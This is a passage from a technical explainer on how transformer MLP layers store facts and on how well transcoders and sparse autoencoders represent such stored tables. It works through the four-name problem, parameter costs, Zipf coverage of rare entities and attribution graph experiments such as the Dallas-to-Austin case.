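|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues, MLP layer alone | 5–150 times fewer | About 20 times more |
| Garcia and colleagues, MLP layer alone | 10–104 times fewer | 6–10 times more |
| Garcia and colleagues, inside a one-layer transformer | 15–63 times fewer | At most 3 times more |

The two papers ran different experiments, so the ranges in the first two rows aren't strictly comparable. The third row is the most relevant to language models, although a one-layer transformer on an artificial task is still very different from them.

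Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer is exactly equivalent to a memory of this kind, after a correction for how its neurons' activations vary together. The theorem gives a way to write down what a layer does, but it doesn't show whether the layer memorized anything, because the proof works for almost any sufficiently large set of inputs, with whatever outputs the layer gives for them. A layer that adds numbers would also qualify, with a list of sums as its "stored facts".

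### Two random tokens and an arbitrary label

The Stanford constructions assume that name vectors have no special relationship to one another. Sums of token vectors break this assumption, which causes the four-name problem. Toy models of two-token memorization cover this harder case.

The model in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* learns a square table of random bits, one for each pair of tokens. It learned the table perfectly once it had about half as many parameters as the table had entries, or about 2 bits per parameter. The best hand-written solution stored 1.58 bits per parameter, which left about a fifth of the trained network's capacity unexplained. An earlier example showed how two neurons can cover a small table in readable blocks, but the trained solutions were spread over nearly all the neurons.

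Interpretability researchers have since turned the problem into a public challenge. They pair tokens at random, give each pair an arbitrary label, and ask for an algorithm that writes weights as good as trained ones. The rules allow closed-form solutions and step-by-step constructions, but not gradient descent or other general-purpose optimizers, because the algorithm is meant to explain how the facts get stored.

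Before setting the challenge, the organizers trained many versions of a one-layer transformer to see which parts matter. Adding an MLP layer let the model learn between 60% and 373% more facts, a much larger effect than that of any other component. Replacing attention with a sum of two token vectors worked as well or better. The challenge therefore uses only an MLP layer that receives such a sum, as in Pythia, with fewer neurons than input tokens.

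The limit on neurons rules out an easy solution. With one more neuron than tokens, the first token can switch off every token's neuron except its own, and the second can set that neuron's activation to a number that stands for the label. The extra neuron is always on and helps turn the number into a label. This stores every possible pair with only two neurons active at a time, but the organizers doubt that a network would learn it.

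### Storing facts in silent neurons

The organizers' own entry to the challenge assigns a set of neurons to each label and requires all of them to be inactive on that label's facts. Each neuron has an output weight of −1 to the labels it is assigned to and 0 to the others. An inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero, so the correct label scores exactly 0, and any label with at least one active neuron scores less.

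The four names show how this works. Suppose that the two real names have the label "basketball" and the two swapped names have the made-up label "baseball". Neurons 1 and 2 belong to basketball, and neurons 3 and 4 to baseball. Their input weights are:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Tim | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Jordan | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
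| Duncan | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

For "Michael Jordan", neuron 1 receives 1 − 1 = 0 and neuron 2 receives −1 + 1 = 0, so both are silent. Neuron 3 receives 1 + 1 = 2 and fires. Neuron 4 receives −2 and stays silent. Doing the same for each name gives:

| Name | Active neuron | Basketball score | Baseball score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Tim Duncan | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | −2 | 0 |
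| Tim Jordan | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Every name gets the right label. Basketball needs two neurons because a neuron that is inactive on both real players cannot fire on both swapped names. This follows from the same equation as the original four-name problem.

This tiny example saves no neurons. In a larger network, each neuron belongs to several labels and must be silent on all of their facts, while any two labels share as few neurons as possible. To choose a neuron's input weights, the algorithm lists the facts on which it must be silent and gives a weight of −1 to the tokens that appear most often among them. If a fact on the list has no token with a weight of −1, both of its tokens get 0. All other tokens get 1, so the neuron fires on as many other pairs as possible. Errors occur when all of a wrong label's neurons are also silent.

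At 90% accuracy, the number of facts the hand-written network can store grows as the model's dimension to the power 1.93, compared with 1.97 for trained networks. Doubling the dimension multiplies the number of facts by about 3.8 for the hand-written network and 3.9 for a trained one. But at any given size, the trained network stores about 9.7 times as many facts. If every answer has to be right, the hand-written network falls further behind as size increases. Keeping its input weights and training only the output weights reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.5 at both levels of accuracy, so a good part of the shortfall comes from the crude output weights of −1 and 0.

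### Would training find the same weights?

Even a construction with the right capacity may store facts differently from a trained network. The silent-neuron network's input weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. A trained network with the same number of facts has weights in three blurred clusters around similar values, but in a trained network filled to capacity the clusters spread out and largely merge. More importantly, trained networks seem to identify facts by which neurons are active, whereas the hand-written one uses which neurons are silent. The organizers also tried adapting the method of Dugan and colleagues. The adapted version stored more facts than their own construction in preliminary tests, but they didn't adopt it because its weights seemed unlike any that gradient descent would produce.

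Training can also fail to find solutions that exist. One version of the organizers' transformer learned unusually few facts, never more than 504 when trained directly. A reader then copied in weights from a similar network without normalization that had stored 672 facts, and this version stored all 672. Capacity theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist, so a training run may not reach them.

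Similar growth laws are therefore weak evidence that trained and hand-written networks work alike. Both have to fit the same number of bits into their weights, and very different methods can do that. The efficient designs do all spread facts over shared weights. If language models store facts near the capacity limit, researchers should expect them to do the same rather than keep each fact in its own neuron. A model with spare capacity could be more readable, which might help explain why Yona and colleagues found single neurons for particular people in Qwen2.5-7B.

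AI agents may already have closed the capacity gap between hand-written and trained networks, but the evidence is provisional. Soon after the challenge appeared, one of the organizers recalled that agents had found hand-written solutions that seemed to perform about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The organizer wanted to verify these solutions before publishing them, and had meanwhile set the agents the harder goal of finding a construction whose weights and activation patterns also look like those of a trained network.

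## What would a transcoder need in order to represent a stored table?

An MLP layer that stores facts efficiently spreads each one over many shared neurons. A transcoder has to produce the same outputs with only a few latents active at a time, so it can't copy this arrangement. Published work on transcoders doesn't seem to compare the alternatives, but the transcoder's formula leaves four ways to handle an entry in the table:

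| Method | Latents active on "Michael Jordan" | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per entity | "Is Michael Jordan" | All his facts at once |
| Shared latents | Several, each of which also fires on other people | Pieces that add up to his facts |
| One latent per attribute | "Plays basketball", "plays for Chicago" and so on | One fact each |
| Error term | None that carry his facts | Nothing, so the facts end up in the error term |

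A real transcoder would probably mix these methods. It might have a latent for Michael Jordan, a shared latent for some lesser-known players, and nothing specific for the rest.

### When an attribute latent is possible

A transcoder latent reads its input linearly, as a neuron does, so the four-name problem applies to it too. In Pythia's first lookup layer, a latent that fires on Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. This rules out a latent that fires only on the names of basketball players, even though such a latent would be easy to label and would reduce the number needed.

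The number of false alarms grows quickly with the number of players a latent covers. Suppose a latent fires on ten players who have ten different first names and ten different surnames. They form 45 pairs. Swapping the surnames within a pair gives two new names, and the latent must fire on at least one of them, so it produces at least 45 false alarms. If it gives all 20 tokens the same weight, it fires on all 90 swapped names. Other latents could cancel these errors. For example, a "Michael Duncan" latent could subtract basketball from the output, but each exception would need its own latent. A skip connection doesn't help, because it is linear and has the same problem.

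Later layers are different because earlier ones have begun to separate the names. Let x stand for the residual stream at a later layer, and define

δ = x(Michael Jordan) + x(Tim Duncan) − x(Michael Duncan) − x(Tim Jordan)

For plain sums of tokens, δ is zero. Suppose that a latent with encoder direction e should be at least m above its threshold on both real players and at least m below it on both swapped names. Adding up the four conditions gives

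e·δ ≥ 4m

An attribute latent is therefore possible only if δ has a nonzero component along e. The hashed codes described earlier meet this condition because they give e·δ = 2. With these codes, a threshold of one half leaves a margin of one half on each side.

In Pythia, the two sides of the four-name equation already differ clearly after layer 2, so the equation no longer rules out an attribute latent from layer 3 onward. But a latent for hundreds of players needs a single encoder direction that works for all of them. Such a direction is easy to find if earlier layers have already written a common basketball signal, and much harder if they have only given each name its own code. A clean "plays basketball" latent would therefore probably get much of its information from an answer the model had already started to retrieve, as the baseball neuron in layer 5 seems to do. Its label would be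 correct, but it would not explain how the model found the sport.

### Latents that fit the text and fail on swapped names

The four-name problem affects training only if the swapped names occur in the training text. Suppose a latent fires on all four names and writes "basketball". If the text mentions Michael Jordan 900 times, Tim Duncan 100 times and each swapped name once, the latent is right 1,000 times out of 1,002. Using two latents instead of one would remove only two errors, and the extra latent can reduce the loss more elsewhere.

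A researcher who labels this latent from the text that activates it will see almost nothing but basketball players, so the label "basketball player" will seem correct. The transcoder's average error will also be low. Only a direct test with "Michael Duncan" would reveal the problem, because the original MLP layer might produce a quite different output from the transcoder's for that name. In that case, the transcoder matches the layer's outputs on ordinary text but computes them differently.

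Sharing is also limited because a latent has only one decoder direction. A shared latent can write "basketball" for both men, but it can't write Chicago for one and San Antonio for the other. Suppose that each player's output is the sum of a sport vector and a team vector, both of length 1 and at right angles. With no latent, the squared error is 2. A shared basketball latent reduces it to 1 for every player it covers, while a latent for Michael Jordan reduces it to 0 for him alone. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the shared latent reduces the total error more unless Jordan accounts for over half of the mentions. In the example above he accounts for 90%, so his own latent would be better.

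The sparsity penalty also favors specific latents. A latent for Jordan's sport and another for his team, each with an activation of 1, add 2λ to the loss. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two vectors needs an activation of about 1.41, so it adds only about 1.41λ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with colored shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent three colors and three shapes, with two latents active for each object. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active for each object. Given enough latents, a transcoder should therefore tend toward one latent per entity, even where attribute latents would work.

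A transcoder that has latents for both individual entities and attributes may use the attribute latents inconsistently. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give an example of this problem, called feature absorption, in which an SAE latent for American cities doesn't fire on New York or Detroit because those cities have their own latents. Similarly, a "plays basketball" latent could fail to fire on Michael Jordan because his own latent already writes "basketball", and anyone who relied on the attribute latent to find basketball players would miss him.

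Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents, so one latent mixes several correlated features. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model with a general feature and a rarer, more specific one, the only latent represented the general feature plus about a quarter as much of the specific one. A latent for athletes in general might similarly pick up traces of the most frequently mentioned athletes. They also trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2b. Hedging fell sharply as the SAEs got wider, but none was free of it. These results are for SAEs, but transcoders probably have similar problems because they minimize the same kind of loss.

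### The cost of one latent per entity

In a model with d dimensions, a latent's encoder and decoder directions have 2d parameters in total, not counting the latent's constant. In Pythia 2.8B, where d is 2,560, that is 5,120 parameters. This number doesn't depend on how many facts the latent represents, because one decoder vector can write a player's sport, team and draft year together. If a latent represented all nine facts about Michael Jordan that Google DeepMind's team tested, it would use about 569 parameters per fact.

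An efficient MLP layer needs far fewer. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store B bits about an entity in B/3.6 weights. The ratio of the two costs is

5,120 ÷ (B/3.6) ≈ 18,400/B

For an entity about which the model has stored 100 bits, the transcoder needs about 184 times as many parameters as the MLP layer. The parameter counts become equal only at about 18,400 bits per entity. A neuron in Pythia has 5,120 weights, the same number as a latent, and each layer has about 10,000 neurons. A transcoder doesn't have to be compact, but with a latent for each of a million entities, it would be about 100 times as large as the layer it imitates.

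Spreading the lookup over several layers increases the number of parameters a transcoder needs. If each of Pythia's five lookup layers contributes something specific to Michael Jordan, each of the five per-layer transcoders needs a latent for him, which takes 25,600 parameters in total. A cross-layer transcoder might need only one latent, which would simplify the attribution graph, but in the design of Ameisen and colleagues that latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. A latent that reads at layer 2 of a 32-layer model would have one encoder and 30 decoders, or 79,360 parameters.

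### Which entities get a latent

It might seem that the sparsity penalty prevents a transcoder from having latents for rare entities. A short calculation shows that it doesn't. Suppose that the MLP layer's output on a name contains a part of length s that is specific to that entity. Without a latent for it, the squared error is s². A latent with a decoder vector of length 1 in the right direction and activation a changes the loss to

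(s − a)² + λa

The best activation is s − λ/2, which saves

(s − λ/2)²

For s = 1 and λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.19. If the entity appears on a fraction p of tokens, the average reduction in loss is 0.81p. The sparsity penalty also applies only on those tokens, so it shrinks in proportion to p, as the improvement in reconstruction does. A latent for a very rare entity therefore still reduces the loss, provided that s is greater than λ/2. The number of latents limits coverage, because each one reduces the average loss more for a common entity than for an equally distinctive rare one. Transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents on each token have no sparsity penalty, but the conclusion is similar because a rare entity's latent takes up a place only when the entity appears.

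*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reaches the same result for SAEs. In its simplest case, each feature is either present or absent, and a present feature adds a loss of 1 if it has no latent and λ if it has one. The best use of N latents is then to give one to each of the N most common features. This idealized derivation assumes that features are orthogonal and that each latent represents only one feature.

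To see how much this leaves out, suppose that a model has stored facts about 10 million entities whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, a common pattern in language in which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose also that a transcoder uses 100,000 latents for the 100,000 most common entities. The share of all mentions that they cover is

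(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000,000) ≈ 12.1 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 72%

The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Entity latents | Mentions covered | Entities covered | Parameters at d = 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 59% | 0.1% | 51 million |
| 100,000 | 72% | 1% | 512 million |
| 1,000,000 | 86% | 10% | 5.1 billion |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 51 billion |

Each tenfold increase in size raises the share of mentions covered by only about 14 percentage points. Actual coverage would be lower than these figures, because a real transcoder also needs latents for grammar, topics and everything else the layer does.

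A transcoder can lack latents for most entities with little effect on its average error. With 100,000 latents, it has none for 99% of the entities, but those entities account for only 28% of mentions. If one token in 20 is the last token of an entity's name, the gap affects 1.4% of all tokens. Test results also depend heavily on how researchers choose the names. Names drawn from ordinary text would have a latent 72% of the time, but names drawn at random from a list of all the entities would have one only 1% of the time. Testing a name as famous as Michael Jordan therefore doesn't show much about whether the transcoder represents the rest of the table.

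Some latents may also be wasted. Michaud and colleagues consider features that span several dimensions, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can lower its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents instead of representing rarer features. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in language models. When their artificial data varied in length as well as direction, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss, so the problem may be less serious in practice.

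### Measured coverage of rare concepts

The best-known measurements of coverage are for SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To check whether a concept had a latent, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically identified the concept.

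The model could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Chemical elements that the training text mentioned often nearly always had a latent, while those it seldom mentioned did not. Templeton and colleagues then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The frequency that a concept needed was similar in all four. A concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below

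1 ÷ (number of alive latents)

Alive latents are those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had only about 12 million alive latents, so its cutoff was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion alive latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. At Pythia's dimensions, that many latents would take about 5 trillion parameters.

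Ten million tokens is a small sample for finding latents that respond to rare entities. If an entity appears once in 50 million tokens, a latent that detects it perfectly has about an 82% chance of not firing in the sample and so being counted as dead. Some of the 65% of latents counted as dead in the largest SAE might have been detectors for rare entities, although many latents in large SAEs probably never do anything useful.

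The rule fits the argument about frequency well, but other explanations are possible. The SAEs' training text was very similar to the model's own, so rare concepts may lack latents partly because the model represents them less clearly. An SAE can also represent a concept through a combination of more general latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This works for an SAE in the middle of a model, where the model has already retrieved those properties. A transcoder for the lookup layers has to produce them from the name, and general latents can do that only where names follow general rules.

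Later research supports the link with frequency, though researchers don't seem to have repeated the count for transcoders. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar failure in an SAE for images of birds. Very few of the photographs showed a bird with purple underparts, and the SAE had no latent for them. The closest match retrieved four images, none of which showed purple underparts. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), concludes that SAEs recover very rare concepts less reliably. It describes specialized SAEs trained with different proportions of particular kinds of text, and warns that an SAE design may appear better only because it was trained on more relevant examples.

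The same remedy could work for transcoders. One trained mostly on text about Google DeepMind's 1,500 athletes would need only 1,500 entity latents, with about 7.7 million parameters in total. It would represent that part of the table, but we would learn little from its latents about how the layer handles other names.

The rare entries seem to exist in current models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has encoded from those it can readily recall. The gap between rare and popular facts was only about 5 percentage points for encoding, but much larger for recall. If a rare name also produces a weaker output in the MLP layer, s is smaller and a latent for that name reduces reconstruction error by less. There is some reason to expect this, since Pythia's early MLP layers produced larger outputs for known athletes than for other names. Rare entities would then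 be less likely to get their own latents, both because they seldom appear and because their outputs are smaller when they do.

### Whether a latent for one person is interpretable

A latent for one person is easy to interpret by the usual test, because the text that activates it has an obvious subject. Templeton and colleagues found SAE latents for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These latents responded to more than the names; for instance, the Earhart latent was active on a passage about a disappearance during an attempt to fly around the world in 1937.

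Such a latent can still have parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, and it split an "Einstein" latent into components such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They take this as evidence that SAE latents are not basic units. If a transcoder had a latent for Michael Jordan, its decoder direction might similarly split into basketball, Chicago and his other attributes, and could then be read as a row of the stored table.

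The encoder would show which name leads to that row. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a latent's encoder direction by the starting vector of every token to see which tokens activate it directly. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested it detects mainly Polish surnames. A similar calculation with Pythia's two lists of name vectors should put "Michael" and "Jordan" at the top for a Michael Jordan latent. It would also reveal a latent that depends almost entirely on "Jordan" and so fires on other people with that surname.

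When both parts are readable, we can explain one prompt briefly: the latent detects Michael Jordan and writes "basketball". Explaining the whole table still takes one label per entity, because each latent is what Google DeepMind's team calls a microfeature. These labels are enough to understand which facts a model used in one answer, but not how the layer fits so many entries into so few neurons.

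*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) considers a latent for a single training example acceptable, provided the model itself memorized that example. If the MLP layer has no separate mechanism for Michael Jordan, then the label "Michael Jordan" can describe a latent accurately and still be misleading about the model.

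## What do transcoders show when a language model recalls a real fact?

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for their 18-layer model to draw an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph shows a mix of most of the methods a transcoder could use in theory. Some latents respond to Jordan, some to basketball, and some to Jordan along with other people or unrelated words.

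Two main paths lead to the answer. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through latents for sports in general, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name "Jordan", where active latents promote latents for discussions of basketball. These raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". A few groups of latents also affect the answer directly, through attention alone.

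The latents in the group labeled "Michael Jordan" are not all specific to him. Ameisen and colleagues assembled the group by hand from latents sensitive to "Michael", a latent that recognizes the full name, latents for other celebrities, and latents that also fire on unrelated concepts. One latent in the group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

The latent for the full name is in layer 1, the first layer of this model with an MLP. The model may still finish the lookup in a later layer, because a CLT latent can write to every later layer and so take over work that the model spreads across several. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT graph replaced with latents in layer 1. In the PLT graph, but not in the CLT graph, Copenhagen latents also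 activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer.

To test the Michael Jordan graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of latents in the original model. Suppressing either the Jordan group or the sport group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball latents also had a large effect. The model therefore seems to use a representation of basketball before producing the word, as Google DeepMind's team found in Pythia.

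### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Some questions require two facts in a row. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their graph, Dallas latents promote Texas latents, and latents for the word "capital" promote a group of latents that prepares the model to name a capital. This group and the Texas latents together promote "Austin". The researchers also found signs of a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

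Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model output words that weren't capitals.

In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues found California latents using a similar prompt about Oakland. They then ran the Dallas prompt with the Texas latents suppressed and the California ones switched on. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt mentioned neither California nor any city in it.

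This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on a representation of the state, but weaker evidence about how the model gets from the state to its capital. A latent's decoder vector can write several facts at once, so the California latents might have supplied some information about Sacramento themselves. Otherwise, the model's later layers looked up the capital by a method that the experiment doesn't reveal.

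### What an arrow explains

The arrow from Texas to "say Austin" explains why one group of latents activates another in the replacement model. But transcoder training has combined the effects of thousands of neurons into the decoder vectors, so the graph can show that the model used the entry "Texas, capital, Austin" without showing which neurons store it or how it is kept separate from the entries for other states.

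In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record the steps a program took on one input. A graph can trace the steps from Dallas to Austin, they write, but can't directly show how models store facts in general. In the telephone-directory comparison, a trace records which line someone read but not how the publisher compiled the book.

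The interventions also confirm less than they might seem to. With attention patterns frozen, changing a latent almost automatically has the predicted effect on any latent it feeds directly, because the arrow between them already measures that effect. The indirect effects and the model's final answer are the real tests, so the change from Austin to Sacramento is stronger evidence than the weakening of the Texas latents.

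Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The Dallas graph shows that a transcoder can reveal the intermediate step in a two-fact question, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### How much passes through error terms

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error terms. Suppose that the answer gets 80% of its input from latents and 20% from error terms, and that those latents get 75% of their input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from earlier error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence that leads all the way back to the tokens:

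0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the explained share of each node's direct input and averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the answer:

(1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.80) ≈ 0.78

Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners. With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. They don't give either score for the Michael Jordan graph, so it is unclear how much of the recall in that graph passes through error terms.

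If the transcoder had no suitable latent for an athlete, the sport could enter the graph through an error term at the athlete's name. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so the graph would show the error term feeding the basketball latents but wouldn't connect it to the name. Ameisen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the latents behind the model's refusal.

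Without error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on 50% of test prompts, which gives a rough idea of the overall fit. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts at random from the Pile, excluding its books, and kept only those on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removed very easy predictions, on which the CLT would probably do better, and all the model's mistakes.

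The 50% match rate is weak evidence about factual recall, because few of the prompts seem to require it. The five published examples from the test set include "Good", followed by "luck", and a sentence about working in a lab "over the", followed by "summer". None of them requires a fact about a particular person or place, and Ameisen and colleagues give no separate match rate for prompts that do.

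Average reconstruction error has the same limitation. It was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest CLT and 21.7% for Haiku's, but names without a latent can make up so few tokens that they barely affect an average, as the earlier calculation showed.

### Facts in open models

Other researchers have reproduced many of these findings on models with public weights. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a software library that builds attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and its documentation uses the Michael Jordan prompt as an example. They warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error terms. According to the joint report, the graphs are generally sensible, but in many cases error terms are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

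Training a transcoder to match the model's outputs more closely doesn't necessarily help. The joint report describes an attempt with GPT-2. A standard measure of the difference between the replacement model's predictions and the original's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score of the graphs also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT of about 2.5 million latents. After pruning, the graph still had 1,182 latents. A person had previously explained a graph for the same prompt using 21 latents in five groups, which gave a replacement score of 0.30. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method put 458 latents into eight groups and raised the score to 0.53. Both scores count any latent outside the groups as unexplained, so the 21-latent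 account of how Gemma gets from Dallas to Austin covers less than a third of the influence on the answer.

Birardi and Paulo then tried to swap facts on a larger scale. For each pair of entities, they suppressed latents related to the first and amplified latents related to the second, and checked whether the model gave the second entity's answer. They compared this with changing the same number of randomly chosen latents in the same layers:

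| Question | Pairs | Success with related latents | Success with random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the artist behind a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The related latents clearly matter, and the model was free to change its attention patterns, which makes the test stricter than one with frozen attention. But the success rates don't measure how well the CLT represents the lookup. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of latents for the input, the intermediate step and the answer, and counted the best result. Some combinations include latents that promote the answer, and amplifying those can change the model's output without any lookup. They made the same number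 of attempts with random latents, so the extra attempts don't explain the difference between the columns.

Facts that the model recalls less readily may be harder to swap in. The method seldom made Gemma name the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. Birardi and Paulo point out that, even without intervention, these capitals had a low probability and often weren't the model's top answer.

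### Known and unknown names

Some latents indicate whether the model recognizes a name. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. The model replied that it couldn't find a record of such a person. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" latents promotes this reply. Latents that fire on a wide range of users' questions activate the group by default, and latents for unfamiliar names activate it further.

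When the question is about Michael Jordan, latents related to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" latents, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Switching on these "known" latents for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the "known answer" latents for Jordan sometimes made the model reply with words such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to prediction, activating the unfamiliar-name latents on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model decline. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the latents' normal activations, so the latents probably capture only part of the mechanism.

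These latents are macrofeatures, since many entities share them, but they don't indicate which sport anyone plays. A model can also recognize a name without recalling the fact it was asked for. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer latents were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model apparently answered because it recognized the name.

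A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, comes closer to testing what an entity's latents contain. It uses Google's public transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model assigned "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. With the name changed to Michael Batkin, the probability was 3.4%. Amplifying Jordan's latents on the Batkin prompt to twice their strength raised it to 12.5% and made "basketball" the top answer.

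The latents evidently carry some information about the sport. But the two names differ by 69.4 percentage points, and the latents accounted for only 9.1 of those points, or about 13%. The rest could come from other latents, error terms or changes in attention. This percentage comes from one pair of names, so it may not be typical.

### Changing a fact underneath the transcoder

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) shows where a fact appears in an attribution graph when the transcoder was not trained on it. Friedman and Song used MEMIT, the editing method described earlier, to change single facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then drew attribution graphs for the edited model using a CLT trained on the original model.

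The arithmetic of the error term suggests what should happen. Suppose that the edit makes an MLP layer add an extra vector Δ when it processes the chosen name. At the first edited layer, the input x is the same as before, so the CLT activates the same latents and predicts the same output. The error term changes from

MLP(x) − CLT(x)

to

MLP(x) + Δ − CLT(x)

The new fact therefore enters the graph only through an error term. Later latents can respond to it, but the graph has no arrow from the name to Δ.

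Friedman and Song's measurements fit this account. Across 20 edits, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects that shared the original answer.

In the Eiffel Tower example, the latents that disappeared were mostly at the last token of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25 of the model's 26 (numbered from 0). The model is about to answer at that point, so these latents probably represent Paris as the answer rather than the step from the tower's name to its city. Such latents can still be useful for controlling the model. In 24 other edits, Friedman and Song took the latents that appeared after the edit and switched on the top 5% in the unedited model. This raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of latents chosen by their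 influence in the graph. The two selection methods worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer.

Retraining the CLT on general text processed by the edited model did not restore the replacement score. One likely reason is that general text seldom mentions any one fact. Facts that the model learned in ordinary training might also end up in error terms if the CLT rarely encountered them, but the experiment didn't test any such facts.

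### Rare names and memorized text

The closest measurement of error on rare names comes from SAEs. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) measures how well they reconstruct n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens such as a first name followed by a surname. It reports that more frequent n-grams have lower reconstruction error and activate fewer latents. The most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common ones share latents with tokens of similar meaning. The argument about frequency predicts this pattern. But a transcoder for the lookup layers has a harder task than an SAE, so its errors on rare names could be larger.

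Nobody appears to have published the corresponding comparison for transcoders, between their error at the last token of a name and how often that name occurs. For a more direct test, researchers could take Google DeepMind's set of 1,500 athletes, replace the outputs of Pythia's five lookup layers with those of transcoders, and check how often the three fixed directions still identify the right sport. Splitting the results by how often each name appears in the training text would show whether the transcoders had captured the whole table or only the entries for the most famous athletes.

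There is even less evidence about memorized text. In an online comment, the researcher Georg Lange mentioned finding that CLTs fail on memorized sequences. Lange had expected these to be the simplest case and couldn't yet explain the result. The comment includes no figures or description of the sequences, so it is unclear how large the failure is or whether it extends to facts about people.

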